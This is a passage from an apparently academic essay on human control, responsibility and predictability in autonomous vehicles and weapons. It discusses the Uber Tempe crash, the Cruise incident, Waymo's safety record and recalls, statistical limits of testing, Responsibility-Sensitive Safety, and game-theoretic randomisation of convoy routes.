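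The experiment had only 24 participants and could have missed weaker links, so the failed predictions do not show that the links are absent. The participants were also in no danger, had no brake and drove for about 14 minutes in total. That is too short to show what happens to a driver's attention after months with a car that rarely makes a mistake.

### What Tesla drivers said

An earlier study used experience from real roads. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, reanalysed interviews with 99 people who were using "Full Self-Driving Beta", a test version of Tesla's driver-assistance software that the company has since replaced. A program searched the transcripts for places where words about braking, accelerating or lanes came close to words such as "safe" or "trust". The researchers then read each passage and judged whether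 the car had done what the driver wanted or expected. If it had, they counted the driver's reason as tracked. Added together, their counts for the four driving tasks are:

| The driver's remark | Reason tracked | Reason not tracked |
|---|---|---|
| Felt safe | 41 | 13 |
| Felt unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trusted the car | 22 | 2 |
| Did not trust the car | 1 | 9 |

Whenever drivers described feeling unsafe, the car had done something they did not want. This overlap is weaker evidence of a link than it seems, because both judgements came from the same passage of a driver's account. For example, a complaint that sudden braking felt unsafe showed both that the driver felt unsafe and that the car had done something unwanted.

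In 13 remarks, drivers said they felt safe although the car had not done what they wanted. Some felt safe because they could easily overrule the car. One kept a foot on the accelerator in case it braked for no reason. Another said that the car often moved into a lane that did not look faster but turned out to be faster ten seconds later. Suryana and colleagues counted this as a failure to track the driver's reasons, because they considered only near reasons. But the driver presumably wanted the faster lane to arrive sooner, and the car served that more distant reason better than the driver's own choice would have.

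It also counted only the driver's reasons. A survey of the people inside a car does not capture a pedestrian's reasons for wanting it to slow down. The study did not try to measure tracing.

### Everyone who can influence the car

*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) covers people other than the driver and sorts them by how closely they can influence a machine. The user is closest, perhaps along with a remote supervisor, followed by designers, manufacturers and those who train the users, and then by governments, regulators and the public. Anyone applying the framework maps how each of them can affect the machine, then checks whether they have the knowledge and ability to do so. Calvert also calls for backups in case one form of control fails, which the original theory did not mention.

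The framework treats control as changing over time. People at a distance can change it deliberately, with a software update, a training course or a new rule. The user and the machine can also change it by learning from experience. Calvert describes this learning as an improvement, in which users come to know the machine better and become more able to step in.

Earlier work by Calvert and colleagues scores how far each person involved with an automated car can control it, but the general framework does not measure control and leaves scoring to specialists in each field. Tracking is the harder condition to fit into the framework, which shows whose reasons might matter but not whether the machine responds to those reasons. The framework is most useful as a list of people to ask about, and a crash in Arizona shows why such a list is needed.

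### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe. The official account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB looks for causes and does not assign legal blame.

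The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. The software then kept reclassifying her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
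| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not identify the vehicle, the unknown object and the bicycle as one thing moving steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

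The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before the impact, when only very hard braking could have prevented it. Uber had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so in such emergencies the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the danger. It did not alert the person in the driving seat when this second began. Afterwards it would brake as hard as its settings allowed only if that could still prevent the crash. That was no longer possible, so the software sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

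The Volvo came from the factory with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled both whenever its own software was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Volvo's system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but in a British test with a real car and a dummy, the system also either avoided the dummy or greatly reduced the car's speed.

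Uber had removed another safeguard about five months before the crash. Until then, two employees had ridden in each test car, one to watch the road and one to make notes. A new tablet made note-taking easier, and Uber gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars.

### The safety driver

Rafaela Vasquez was in the driving seat that night. Her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put it. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, which would probably have been enough to prevent the crash or make it less severe.

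The NTSB linked Vasquez's distraction to automation complacency, the decline in attention when people supervise a machine that rarely fails. Researchers have also found it in air traffic control, aviation accidents and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare, so improving the machine can make its supervisor less reliable. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. The learning from experience that Calvert describes can reduce control as well as increase it, because a driver may learn that watching is almost always unnecessary.

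Complacency does not fully explain Vasquez's inattention. She had brought something to watch and put her phone in place before the drive began, and the NTSB calls one of her long looks at it deliberate. But Uber had reason to expect this behaviour, since it had caught 18 of its operators breaking its ban on phones in the previous year. Cameras in the cars filmed the operators, but managers seldom looked at the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings, and she had received a reward for her performance a few months before the drive.

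### Who answered for it

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of another Arizona county, as Polk (2019) explains in a letter. She found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Her office gave no further reasons, according to the American law firm Jones Day (2019). Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family by then (Fortune, 2019).

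Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Newsday (2023) reported. A court could later reduce the conviction to a misdemeanour, according to LAist.

The car failed the tracking condition, but in a different way from the Tesla that did not distinguish a white truck from the sky. Uber's software detected something in good time, but it kept discarding the evidence of the pedestrian's movement. It therefore could not respond to the public's reason for wanting a car to slow down, which is that a person is walking into its path. It did respond to one of Uber's reasons, the wish to avoid needless braking. Uber accepted more misses in return for fewer false alarms and relied on the operator to deal with the misses.

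The car and an attentive operator together might have met the tracking condition, because the operator would have seen Herzberg and braked. But tracking depends on what would happen across many drives, and a car that needs a bored person to keep watching does not avoid pedestrians reliably. A second operator, or an alarm that sounded when Vasquez looked away, would have made the car and operator together more reliable.

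Vasquez seems to have met the tracing condition, at least in part. Uber had trained her for three weeks, including on the software's limits, and the NTSB ruled out lack of knowledge as a factor. She knew that watching the road was her job and that Uber banned phones. She was therefore responsible for not watching, but it is less clear that she was responsible for everything that followed. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that people should not be held responsible for more than they can control, and she could not have restored the automatic braking that Uber had switched off or improved the software's memory.

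Uber's engineers knew how the software treated a changed classification and why it delayed braking. Its trainers taught operators to look out for people crossing in the wrong place, so the company knew that its cars would meet them. But the NTSB's findings make it doubtful that any one person at Uber both understood the danger and expected to answer for it. The company had no safety department or formal safety plan, and its head of operations served as safety manager without experience in the role. This resembles Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's case in which programmers understand a weapon but commanders take responsibility for using it. One could answer that the head of operations was in a position to learn of the danger and should have done so. Responsibility would then trace to that manager, whom nobody prosecuted.

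Uber's changes after the crash suggest how much control the company had before it. Uber left Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay, made the software remember an object's movements when its classification changed, and went back to two people in each car. New cameras alerted the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. A company that already knows how a crash happened can easily write software that avoids it, so the simulation is weak evidence of how the software would handle other crashes. Still, Uber could have prevented this crash in several ways, and Vasquez only by watching the road.

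Arizona also had some indirect control. The NTSB listed the state's weak oversight of testing as contributing to the crash, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there, which drugs may have affected.

### Remote staff

Nobody in a driverless taxi has the job of watching the road, but people elsewhere can still communicate with the car. Calvert places a remote supervisor on the boundary between near and distant control, because this person is far from the car but can change what it does while it drives.

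A remote driver steers and brakes over a radio link, whereas a remote assistant only supplies information or advice. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has described its remote staff as assistants. For example, when a car's software cannot determine which lanes are open at a building site, it sends the assistant a question with live camera images. The assistant answers or suggests a path, but the software continues to drive and may reject the suggestion.

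Remote help suits a car that can wait. At 45 mph (72 km/h), a car travels 20 metres every second. Even Vasquez, who was at the wheel, took about a second to start steering after she looked up. A remote worker would also have to wait for the images to arrive and then make sense of a street they had not been watching. If Uber's software had called for help when it first predicted the collision, the worker would have had 1.2 seconds to do all of this.

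A car can gain time by stopping. Arizona's rules for cars with nobody inside, issued a few weeks before the crash, required them to be able to reach what regulators call a minimal risk condition, for example by coming to a complete stop after the driving system fails. But Uber's system reported no faults during the trip, so an instruction to stop and call for help after a fault would not have stopped the car. The software would have had to treat its own changing classifications as a sign that something was wrong, and only its engineers could have made it do so. Remote assistants depend on this kind of engineering decision because they cannot respond unless the car sends a request.

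Assistants who wait for questions are less exposed to complacency than supervisors because they do not have to watch a machine that rarely fails, but they begin each case knowing nothing about the minutes before it. A remote supervisor who watches continuously would know more, but would face the same boredom as Vasquez, possibly with several cars to watch.

### Control of an empty car

Remote assistants can be responsible for their answers. An assistant who wrongly tells a car that a closed lane is open may be to blame for what follows, if they could see that the lane was closed and knew how the car would use the answer. But an assistant cannot fairly be held responsible if the car hits a pedestrian without having asked for help, because the assistant had neither the authority nor the ability to prevent the collision. Passengers have even less control, since they choose little more than the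 destination.

Most control over an empty car therefore lies with the engineers who decide how it drives and when it asks for help, and with the managers who choose its streets, its speed limit and the number of remote staff. The tracing condition requires a particular person, so naming "the company" is not enough. After the crash, Uber created a separate safety department and hired people with more than 20 years of safety management experience to lead it. This comes closer to meeting the condition, provided that those people can keep a car off the road.

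Removing the driver may make responsibility easier to trace. Uber's engineers could rely on the operator to avoid pedestrians who crossed in the wrong place, but a company that runs cars without drivers has to make the cars avoid them. After a crash, it cannot say that the driver should have been watching. It might still try to blame a remote assistant, but investigators could check that claim only if the company had recorded what the car sent, when the message arrived and what the assistant answered.

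## What can be promised about failure and predictability

When a company takes the driver out of a car, nobody is left to catch the software's mistakes. The public will want to know how often it makes them. No company can truthfully promise that its software will never make a mistake, so engineers make weaker promises, which people easily confuse with one another.

### Five different promises

No existing car is fail-proof, because bad weather or worn parts can make any of them fail.

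A fail-safe machine fails into a harmless state. On a heavy lorry, compressed air holds back powerful springs, and if the air leaks out, the springs apply the brakes. A fail-operational machine keeps working after a fault. Most passenger cars have two separate hydraulic brake circuits, so if one leaks, the other still slows the car, though less strongly. A driverless car needs more fail-operational protection than an ordinary car because nobody inside can take over if the steering motor or the main computer stops working.

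A machine is reliable if it rarely fails at a given task in given conditions, like a car that starts on 999 mornings out of 1,000. It is predictable if people can foresee what it will do. An old car that never starts in freezing weather is unreliable in winter, but it is predictable, so its owner can make other plans. A driverless taxi that always arrives safely by a route nobody could have guessed is reliable, but its route is unpredictable.

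Whether a state is harmless depends on where the machine is. A stationary car is harmless at the kerb but dangerous in the fast lane. A missile-defence gun that shuts down whenever a target's identity is uncertain will not hit an airliner, but it leaves the ship undefended. Kapusta and colleagues say that ensuring a military system fails safely is one of the challenges that go beyond ordinary software testing.

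Fail-safe and fail-operational designs also help only if something triggers them. A leak mechanically triggers the lorry's spring brakes, but Uber's software in Tempe never registered a fault.

### The Cruise crash

A fallback can itself do harm. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked hard, but hit her and stopped on top of her. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and started the fallback programmed for that case, which was to pull out of traffic. The taxi drove about 20 feet (6 metres) with the woman trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

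Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, because a car standing in a traffic lane may cause a second crash. Here the manoeuvre worked as designed, but the software had chosen it based on incorrect information about the collision. Staying in place would have done less harm. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software to keep them stationary after a crash like this one. That corrected the known case, but a fallback still needs accurate information about the car's situation at the moment when that information is most likely to be wrong.

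California's regulator suspended Cruise's permits later that month and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. According to the California State Assembly, Cruise lost both its permit to carry passengers and its permit to test without a driver.

### Why no test can show zero risk

Suppose that a car causes some kind of harm at an average rate of r times per mile, and that each mile is independent of the others. The chance that it drives n miles without causing that harm is then approximately

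e^(−rn)

If the car does complete n miles without an event, r is probably not large, because a car with a large r would have needed a lot of luck. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies e^(−rn) = 0.05, which gives rn = ln 20, or very nearly 3. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore

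r ≈ 3/n

A million miles without a crash shows only that the car probably crashes fewer than three times per million miles. More crash-free driving lowers that limit, but no finite distance brings it to zero.

Deaths are rare enough to make this a practical problem. In 2024, about 1.2 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher, a company would have to drive them 250 million miles without a death, or about 395 million miles with one. Showing that the cars are safer would take much longer. If their true death rate were 20% below the human one, the company would typically need around 4.5 billion miles to distinguish the difference from chance.

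The calculation also assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same. Companies change their software every few weeks or months, and strictly speaking the count restarts each time. The surroundings can change too. Kapusta and colleagues point out that a passenger jet is unlikely to land on a highway, but that people expect a self-driving car to avoid hitting one that does. No plausible amount of test driving would include that event.

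The same bound applies to weapons. If a weapon attacks the right target in 300 trials out of 300, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%.

### Waymo's record

Waymo's taxis, which now run in 15 metropolitan areas, have driven far enough for useful comparisons of injuries, but not of deaths. By the end of June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

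| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Anyone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The first row amounts to 841 fewer crashes with injuries. The figures include every such crash in which a Waymo car hit something or was hit, regardless of who was at fault or whether the injured people were inside or outside the car.

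Human crash records are incomplete, so it matters how Waymo calculated the human crash rate. Waymo's crash data come from reports that federal rules require it to file. The human data come from police reports in the counties where Waymo operates, and cover only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, excluding freeways. Drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. It also gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, since crowded districts have more crashes per mile. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the 82% would fall to about 74%, so the conclusion does not depend on that correction.

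The average human driver may be too low a standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars with poor brakes. Waymo accepts that a comparison with sober drivers would be valuable, but says that nobody knows how many miles sober and drunk people drive. The age of the cars seems to explain little of the difference in safety. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models.

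Waymo has an interest in these results, but an independent study found similar ones. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers. The study covered about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that an ordinary person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The institute could not do the same for other companies because they do not disclose how far their cars drive.

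Waymo's record is weaker evidence about deaths. Its 271 million miles exceed the 250 million in the calculation above, but that figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. In one, in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car ran into a line of vehicles that included an empty, stationary Waymo. Waymo says that it has not driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference in deaths. Its result for serious injuries and deaths combined is impressive, at about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. However, a few more crashes would change the percentage noticeably.

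Waymo's cars do fail, but if a regulator had kept them off the road until they were fail-proof, and people had driven the same miles, there would probably have been several hundred more crashes with injuries. This supports allowing cars that are safer than human drivers, even though they will sometimes hurt someone whom a human driver would not have hurt, but it does not excuse a company for leaving a known fault in place.

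### Closed lanes, police signals and school buses

Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven into stretches closed for construction. The company opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and stopped them in May 2026, after these incidents. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports 13 such incidents and a recall of about 4,000 cars. Freeway rides resumed on 29 July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

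The fault returned on 5 November, when three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too.

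Waymo then issued two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). One concerned closed freeway lanes, which Waymo's cars had entered eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November. At the end of November, Waymo's only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. The other recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) links it to a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions before something briefly obstructed the officer. Waymo finished updating the software to address this on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

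This does not contradict the injury figures, which describe other roads. No one was hurt in the eleven closed-lane incidents, but by the same reasoning that gives 3/n, eleven harmless incidents are compatible with a chance of injury as high as 24% per incident. With a possible risk that high to road workers on foot, the department had reason to act before someone was hit.

The incidents also show that a fleet fails differently from a population of drivers. If one person misreads a row of cones, the next driver will probably read it correctly. Waymo's cars run much the same software, so a situation that one car mishandles may cause all of them to fail, as happened three times during one evening's closure. Waymo called the episodes largely isolated, but this is hard to reconcile with the shared software and the recall in the spring. Shared software also means that one good update fixes every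 car at once.

An update can also fail to fix the problem it targets. In late 2025, Waymo released software to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, and American safety regulators are investigating whether it worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after the company said it had installed the update.

### What a mathematical guarantee proves

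Since testing cannot rule out failure, some engineers have tried to prove that a car will drive safely. The best-known attempt is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which researchers at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving systems, proposed in 2017. It turns a few rules of careful driving into formulas. One of them gives the smallest safe gap behind another car:

gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

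Here v is the speed of the rear car and u the speed of the front car. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can, at a rate B. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, accelerates at a rate a during that time, and then brakes at no less than b. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car travels before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car travels. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

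Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 3, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The safe gap is then about 43 metres. A car that keeps this gap provably cannot run into the car in front, as long as the assumptions hold.

The proof depends heavily on its assumptions. If the road is wet and the rear car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs a gap of about 62 metres, so a car that left 43 metres may crash. The proof also assumes that the sensors have detected the other car and measured its speed correctly. A Tesla that classified a truck as sky could have obeyed the formula perfectly, because its software had registered no vehicle ahead.

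Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee is only that the car will not be to blame for a collision, as the rules define blame. Other drivers may still run into it, and a careful car can do little about an inattentive driver behind it. Waymo's cars, for example, had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

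The most serious criticism is that a car may be able to keep its guarantee only by hardly moving. A car that never leaves the garage is perfectly safe, as Shetty, Yu and colleagues (2020) remark in *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity*. They work through a left turn across oncoming traffic at an American junction, where a queue of vehicles hides the lane that the car has to cross. An oncoming driver first sees the turning car from 12 metres away, reacts in 0.7 seconds and brakes at 4 metres per second squared. That driver can stop in time only if

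v² ≤ 2 × 4 × (12 − 0.7v)

This holds up to about 17 mph (27 km/h). At 25 mph, the oncoming car covers nearly 8 of the 12 metres before its driver touches the brakes, and then needs almost 16 more metres to stop. A reaction time of 0.7 seconds is also optimistic, since many drivers take twice as long. A car that could go only with a guarantee would therefore have to wait for the queue to clear, perhaps for a long time, or take another route.

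Shetty and colleagues conclude that a car must either accept a small chance of collision or get information from outside, for example from a sensor at the junction that can see the hidden lane. They expected many crashes of this kind to persist if cars had to rely on their own sensors. Waymo's results at intersections suggest that they were too pessimistic about what careful driving can achieve, although Waymo's record also benefits from software that avoids awkward left turns. Their mathematical point still stands, because nobody has proved that Waymo's cars cannot have such a crash, even though the rate is low.

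### Unpredictability that nobody intended

A machine can be unpredictable without failing. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a report for UNIDIR, Holland Michel (2020) distinguishes technical from operational predictability. Technical predictability concerns whether the machine does its task in the field as well and as consistently as it did before, while operational predictability concerns whether people can foresee its particular actions.

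The tunnel-mapping drone that Taddeo and Blanchard worry about comes from this report. If the drone always returned with an accurate map, it would be technically predictable, but its operators still could not predict which way it would turn. Holland Michel infers that every autonomous system has some operational unpredictability because people use it in situations they cannot fully anticipate.

Wood accepts this but denies that it is troubling. A commander who sends soldiers into the tunnels cannot say which way they will turn either. Even the simplest program, which always gives the same output for the same input, is unpredictable in this sense to someone who does not know the input. Wood argues that people should ask whether they can predict what the machine will do in a given situation. The operators may not know whether there is a collapsed passage ahead, but still know that the drone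 will turn back if it meets one.

This is a good reply, and it fits the account of tracking, which also rests on what a system would do if the facts were different. But a commander has to combine both kinds of knowledge. The chance that a weapon does something harmful is a sum over all the situations it might meet:

chance of harm = Σ (chance of meeting the situation × chance of harm in that situation)

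Wood's conditional prediction supplies the second factor in each term, while the first, how often a situation arises, depends on where the machine operates. The sum can therefore rise sharply when the machine moves somewhere new, even if the machine itself is unchanged. A car that handles lane closures badly may do little harm on quiet streets and a great deal on a freeway under repair. Wood's limits on where and for how long a weapon operates reduce the first factor, even if nobody understands the machine any better.

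Conditional prediction is also harder with an opaque machine. People must describe a situation before they can predict what will follow, and a neural network may respond to differences that no human description would mention. Small changes to an input can cause a network to make errors, so two photographs of the same tractor may look identical to a commander but produce different outputs. Wood grants, for the sake of argument, that opacity may undermine such prediction, and relies on long experience with a particular machine to compensate.

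Machines that work together can also be unpredictable because of emergent behaviour, which arises from the interaction of many parts and is hard to work out from any one of them. Daniel Trusilo discusses this in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*. Ants, for example, build elaborate nests through emergent behaviour. In a swarm of drones, each drone may become harder to predict while the swarm as a whole becomes more reliable, since the others can cover for any that are lost. Trusilo concludes that people who demand predictability must say at which level they want it. Predictability at the level of the swarm may be enough for searching an area. But if individual drones can kill, each one would seem to need to be predictable too, because a single drone can endanger the people below it.

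### Weapons that learn in the field

Wood's reply assumes that the machine will keep responding as it does now. Blanchard and Taddeo's objection concerns weapons for which this is false. According to Wood, they argue that machine learning makes weapons inherently unpredictable, and that the problem is worst when a weapon keeps learning after its release.

An ordinary trained network is fixed when it leaves the factory, so testers can show it a situation and record what it does. A network that learns in the field changes with every experience. To predict its response to a tractor on Friday, its commander would need to know what it had encountered since Monday, in what order, and what it had learned each time. The commander cannot know this in advance, for the same reason that nobody can draw the tunnels beforehand. Wood considers uncertainty about the world harmless, but here it makes the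 machine's own rules uncertain too. Matthias's self-adjusting lift is a civilian example.

Learning in the field also weakens testing. The bound of 3/n applies only to an unchanging system, so it no longer holds once a weapon has altered itself. The law of war obliges many states to examine, before they adopt a new weapon, whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The results of that examination may not hold after the weapon changes.

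Armies also deploy soldiers who keep learning in the field. But officers have a lifetime's experience of how people change, which they lack for networks, and a network that learns the wrong lesson cannot be asked about it or held responsible as a soldier can.

A narrower reply is that a weapon that learns in the field is harder to approve, but not impossible to approve. Wood cites McFarland and Assaad, two scholars of weapons law, who think such learning calls for a much stricter review but does not by itself make a weapon unlawful. An army could, for instance, let a drone learn how to fly in a crosswind while keeping its rules for choosing targets fixed. Blanchard and Taddeo's objection would then apply mainly to the flying, where surprises are less likely to kill the wrong person. An army could also collect what its weapons encounter, train a new version at home and test it before release.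 Waymo improves its cars in roughly this way, and each version stays fixed so that people can examine it. But as the school buses show, testing between versions helps only if the tests include the situation that matters.

### As low as reasonably practicable

If some unpredictability always remains, people need a way to decide how much to accept. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) address this problem in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, a report for the Alan Turing Institute. They point out that a system's output can follow correctly from its design and still be something that nobody wanted or could have foreseen at deployment. Removing every bug would therefore not make the system predictable.

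They propose adapting the safety-engineering principle that risk must be "as low as reasonably practical". British law has applied the idea to workplaces since a coal-mining case of 1949. An employer must keep reducing a risk until the money, time and trouble needed for the next precaution would be grossly out of proportion to the danger it removes. For the tank-hunting weapon, the principle would almost certainly require a timer that switches it off after an hour, since a timer is cheap. Whether it would require a second kind of sensor depends on how many mistakes the sensor would prevent and how much it would add to the weapon's weight and price.

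This demand is more honest than fail-proofness because people can meet it. But it requires them to weigh risks, and they can't weigh an outcome they haven't foreseen. The best response is to take precautions that limit the consequences of any surprise. For example, an army can know that a drone won't cause harm beyond the range of its battery, even without knowing what the drone might do wrong.

Fairness is a harder problem. A mining company that neglects a precaution may have to compensate its own workers, whereas an army benefits from an unpredictable weapon while foreign civilians bear most of the risk. The army is therefore likely to consider many precautions unreasonably expensive. Taddeo and colleagues say that the acceptable risk should fall as the impact of a decision grows, and that their framework would not be enough on its own. For a decision to kill, the acceptable risk might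 be so low that no weapon that recognises people by an opaque method could stay within it.

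## Unpredictability as a military advantage

Armies try to make their weapons surprise their own side less often, but they may want those weapons to surprise the enemy more often. Game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each side's best choice depends on what the other does, shows when surprising the enemy helps and by how much.

### A convoy with two roads

A supply convoy can take road A or road B, and the enemy has enough troops to ambush only one of them. An ambush does more damage on A, which has no cover. The convoy's losses are:

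| | Enemy waits on A | Enemy waits on B |
|---|---|---|
| Convoy takes A | 10 | 0 |
| Convoy takes B | 0 | 5 |

If the convoy always takes the same road, the enemy will eventually notice and wait there. The convoy then loses 10 per trip on road A or 5 on road B, so a predictable convoy loses at least 5 per trip.

Suppose instead that the commander chooses at random before each trip, taking A with probability p. The average loss is 10p if the enemy waits on A and 5(1 − p) if it waits on B. An enemy who knows p will wait wherever the loss is larger, so the convoy does best when the two are equal:

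10p = 5(1 − p), which gives p = 1/3

The convoy should therefore take A one time in three. Its average loss is then 10/3, or about 3.3, wherever the enemy waits. If the enemy also waits on A one time in three, the convoy loses an average of 10/3 on either road, so no other plan can reduce its average loss. Game theorists call this pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium because neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy.

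Randomizing with the wrong probabilities may not help. A convoy that tosses a fair coin loses an average of 5 if the enemy always waits on A, which is no better than always taking B.

The benefit of randomising also depends on the stakes. If a convoy loses *a* when ambushed on road A and *b* when ambushed on road B, the best mixture loses an average of *ab*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* is 10 and *b* is only 1, the best mixture loses about 0.91 and always taking B loses 1, so randomising is hardly worthwhile. It also makes the worst case worse, because the convoy will sometimes lose 10 on a trip instead of at most 1.

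### Knowing the odds and knowing the draw

The commander could publish the one-in-three rule without helping the enemy, because the average loss is the same wherever the enemy waits. The enemy gains only by learning the result of a particular draw. If it learned every result in time, it would always wait on the right road, and the average loss would be

(1/3 × 10) + (2/3 × 5) = 20/3

This loss is about 6.7, twice the loss when the draws stay secret and more than the 5 the convoy would lose by always taking B. A commander who cannot keep the draws secret should therefore not randomise in this way.

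A regular pattern also makes the draws predictable. A convoy that keeps repeating the routes B, B, A takes A exactly one time in three, but an enemy who notices the pattern can predict every later choice. Each draw must therefore be independent of the earlier ones.

### Should a weapon be unpredictable?

One argument for unpredictable weapons is that explainability could help the enemy. If everyone could observe a weapon's parameters, such as the weights of its neural network, the weapon would be explainable, but the enemy could then predict what it would do and gain an advantage. The weapon should therefore be unpredictable to the enemy and perhaps, within limits, to its own side. According to this argument, the weapon would be most effective if it could actively deceive the enemy, as long as it obeyed the law of war and did not endanger the army using it.

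The argument's first step is wrong because observing a weapon's parameters does not make the weapon explainable. Anyone can download an openly published neural network and read its weights, but they may still be unable to explain its outputs.

An enemy who knows a weapon's parameters cannot always predict what it will do. With a copy of an ordinary network, the enemy can test how it responds to any picture, which is a serious advantage. But to predict what the weapon will do on a given day, the enemy must also know what its sensors will detect and, if the software chooses at random, the result of that random choice. An enemy may also be able to predict a weapon whose design is completely secret. If a drone always turns left when a missile approaches, the enemy will notice after a few encounters.

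Prediction helps the enemy in the convoy example, where one side's loss is the other's gain. But being predictable can be an advantage when both sides want to avoid the same outcome, as two drivers do when heading towards each other on a narrow road. For example, an army may want its enemy to know that a ship's gun will certainly fire at incoming missiles, since this may discourage an attack. Soldiers who want to surrender need to know that a weapon will spare them, and the army using the weapon also benefits if they surrender sooner.

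The suggestion that a weapon might be unpredictable to its own side needs the most care. The convoy's commander has to know the possible roads and their probabilities, and gains nothing from not knowing them. The one good reason not to know the result of the random draw in advance is that nobody can then leak it. The convoy's leader could make the draw at the fork, although friendly units would then find it harder to plan around the convoy. "Within limits" should therefore mean that the army chooses the options and their probabilities and leaves only the draw to chance.

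Opacity is a poor way to make a weapon unpredictable to an enemy. If an opaque network always responds to the same input in the same way, an enemy who has captured a copy and studied it for months may predict it quite well, even when the weapon's own commander cannot.

### Secrecy and randomness

An army can classify its explanations of a weapon, but secrecy doesn't protect it in the same way as randomness. A convoy that secretly favours route B is safe only until the enemy discovers the habit by spying or watching the road. If it instead randomises its route correctly, there is no habit to discover, and it only has to keep the next choice of route secret for perhaps a few hours.

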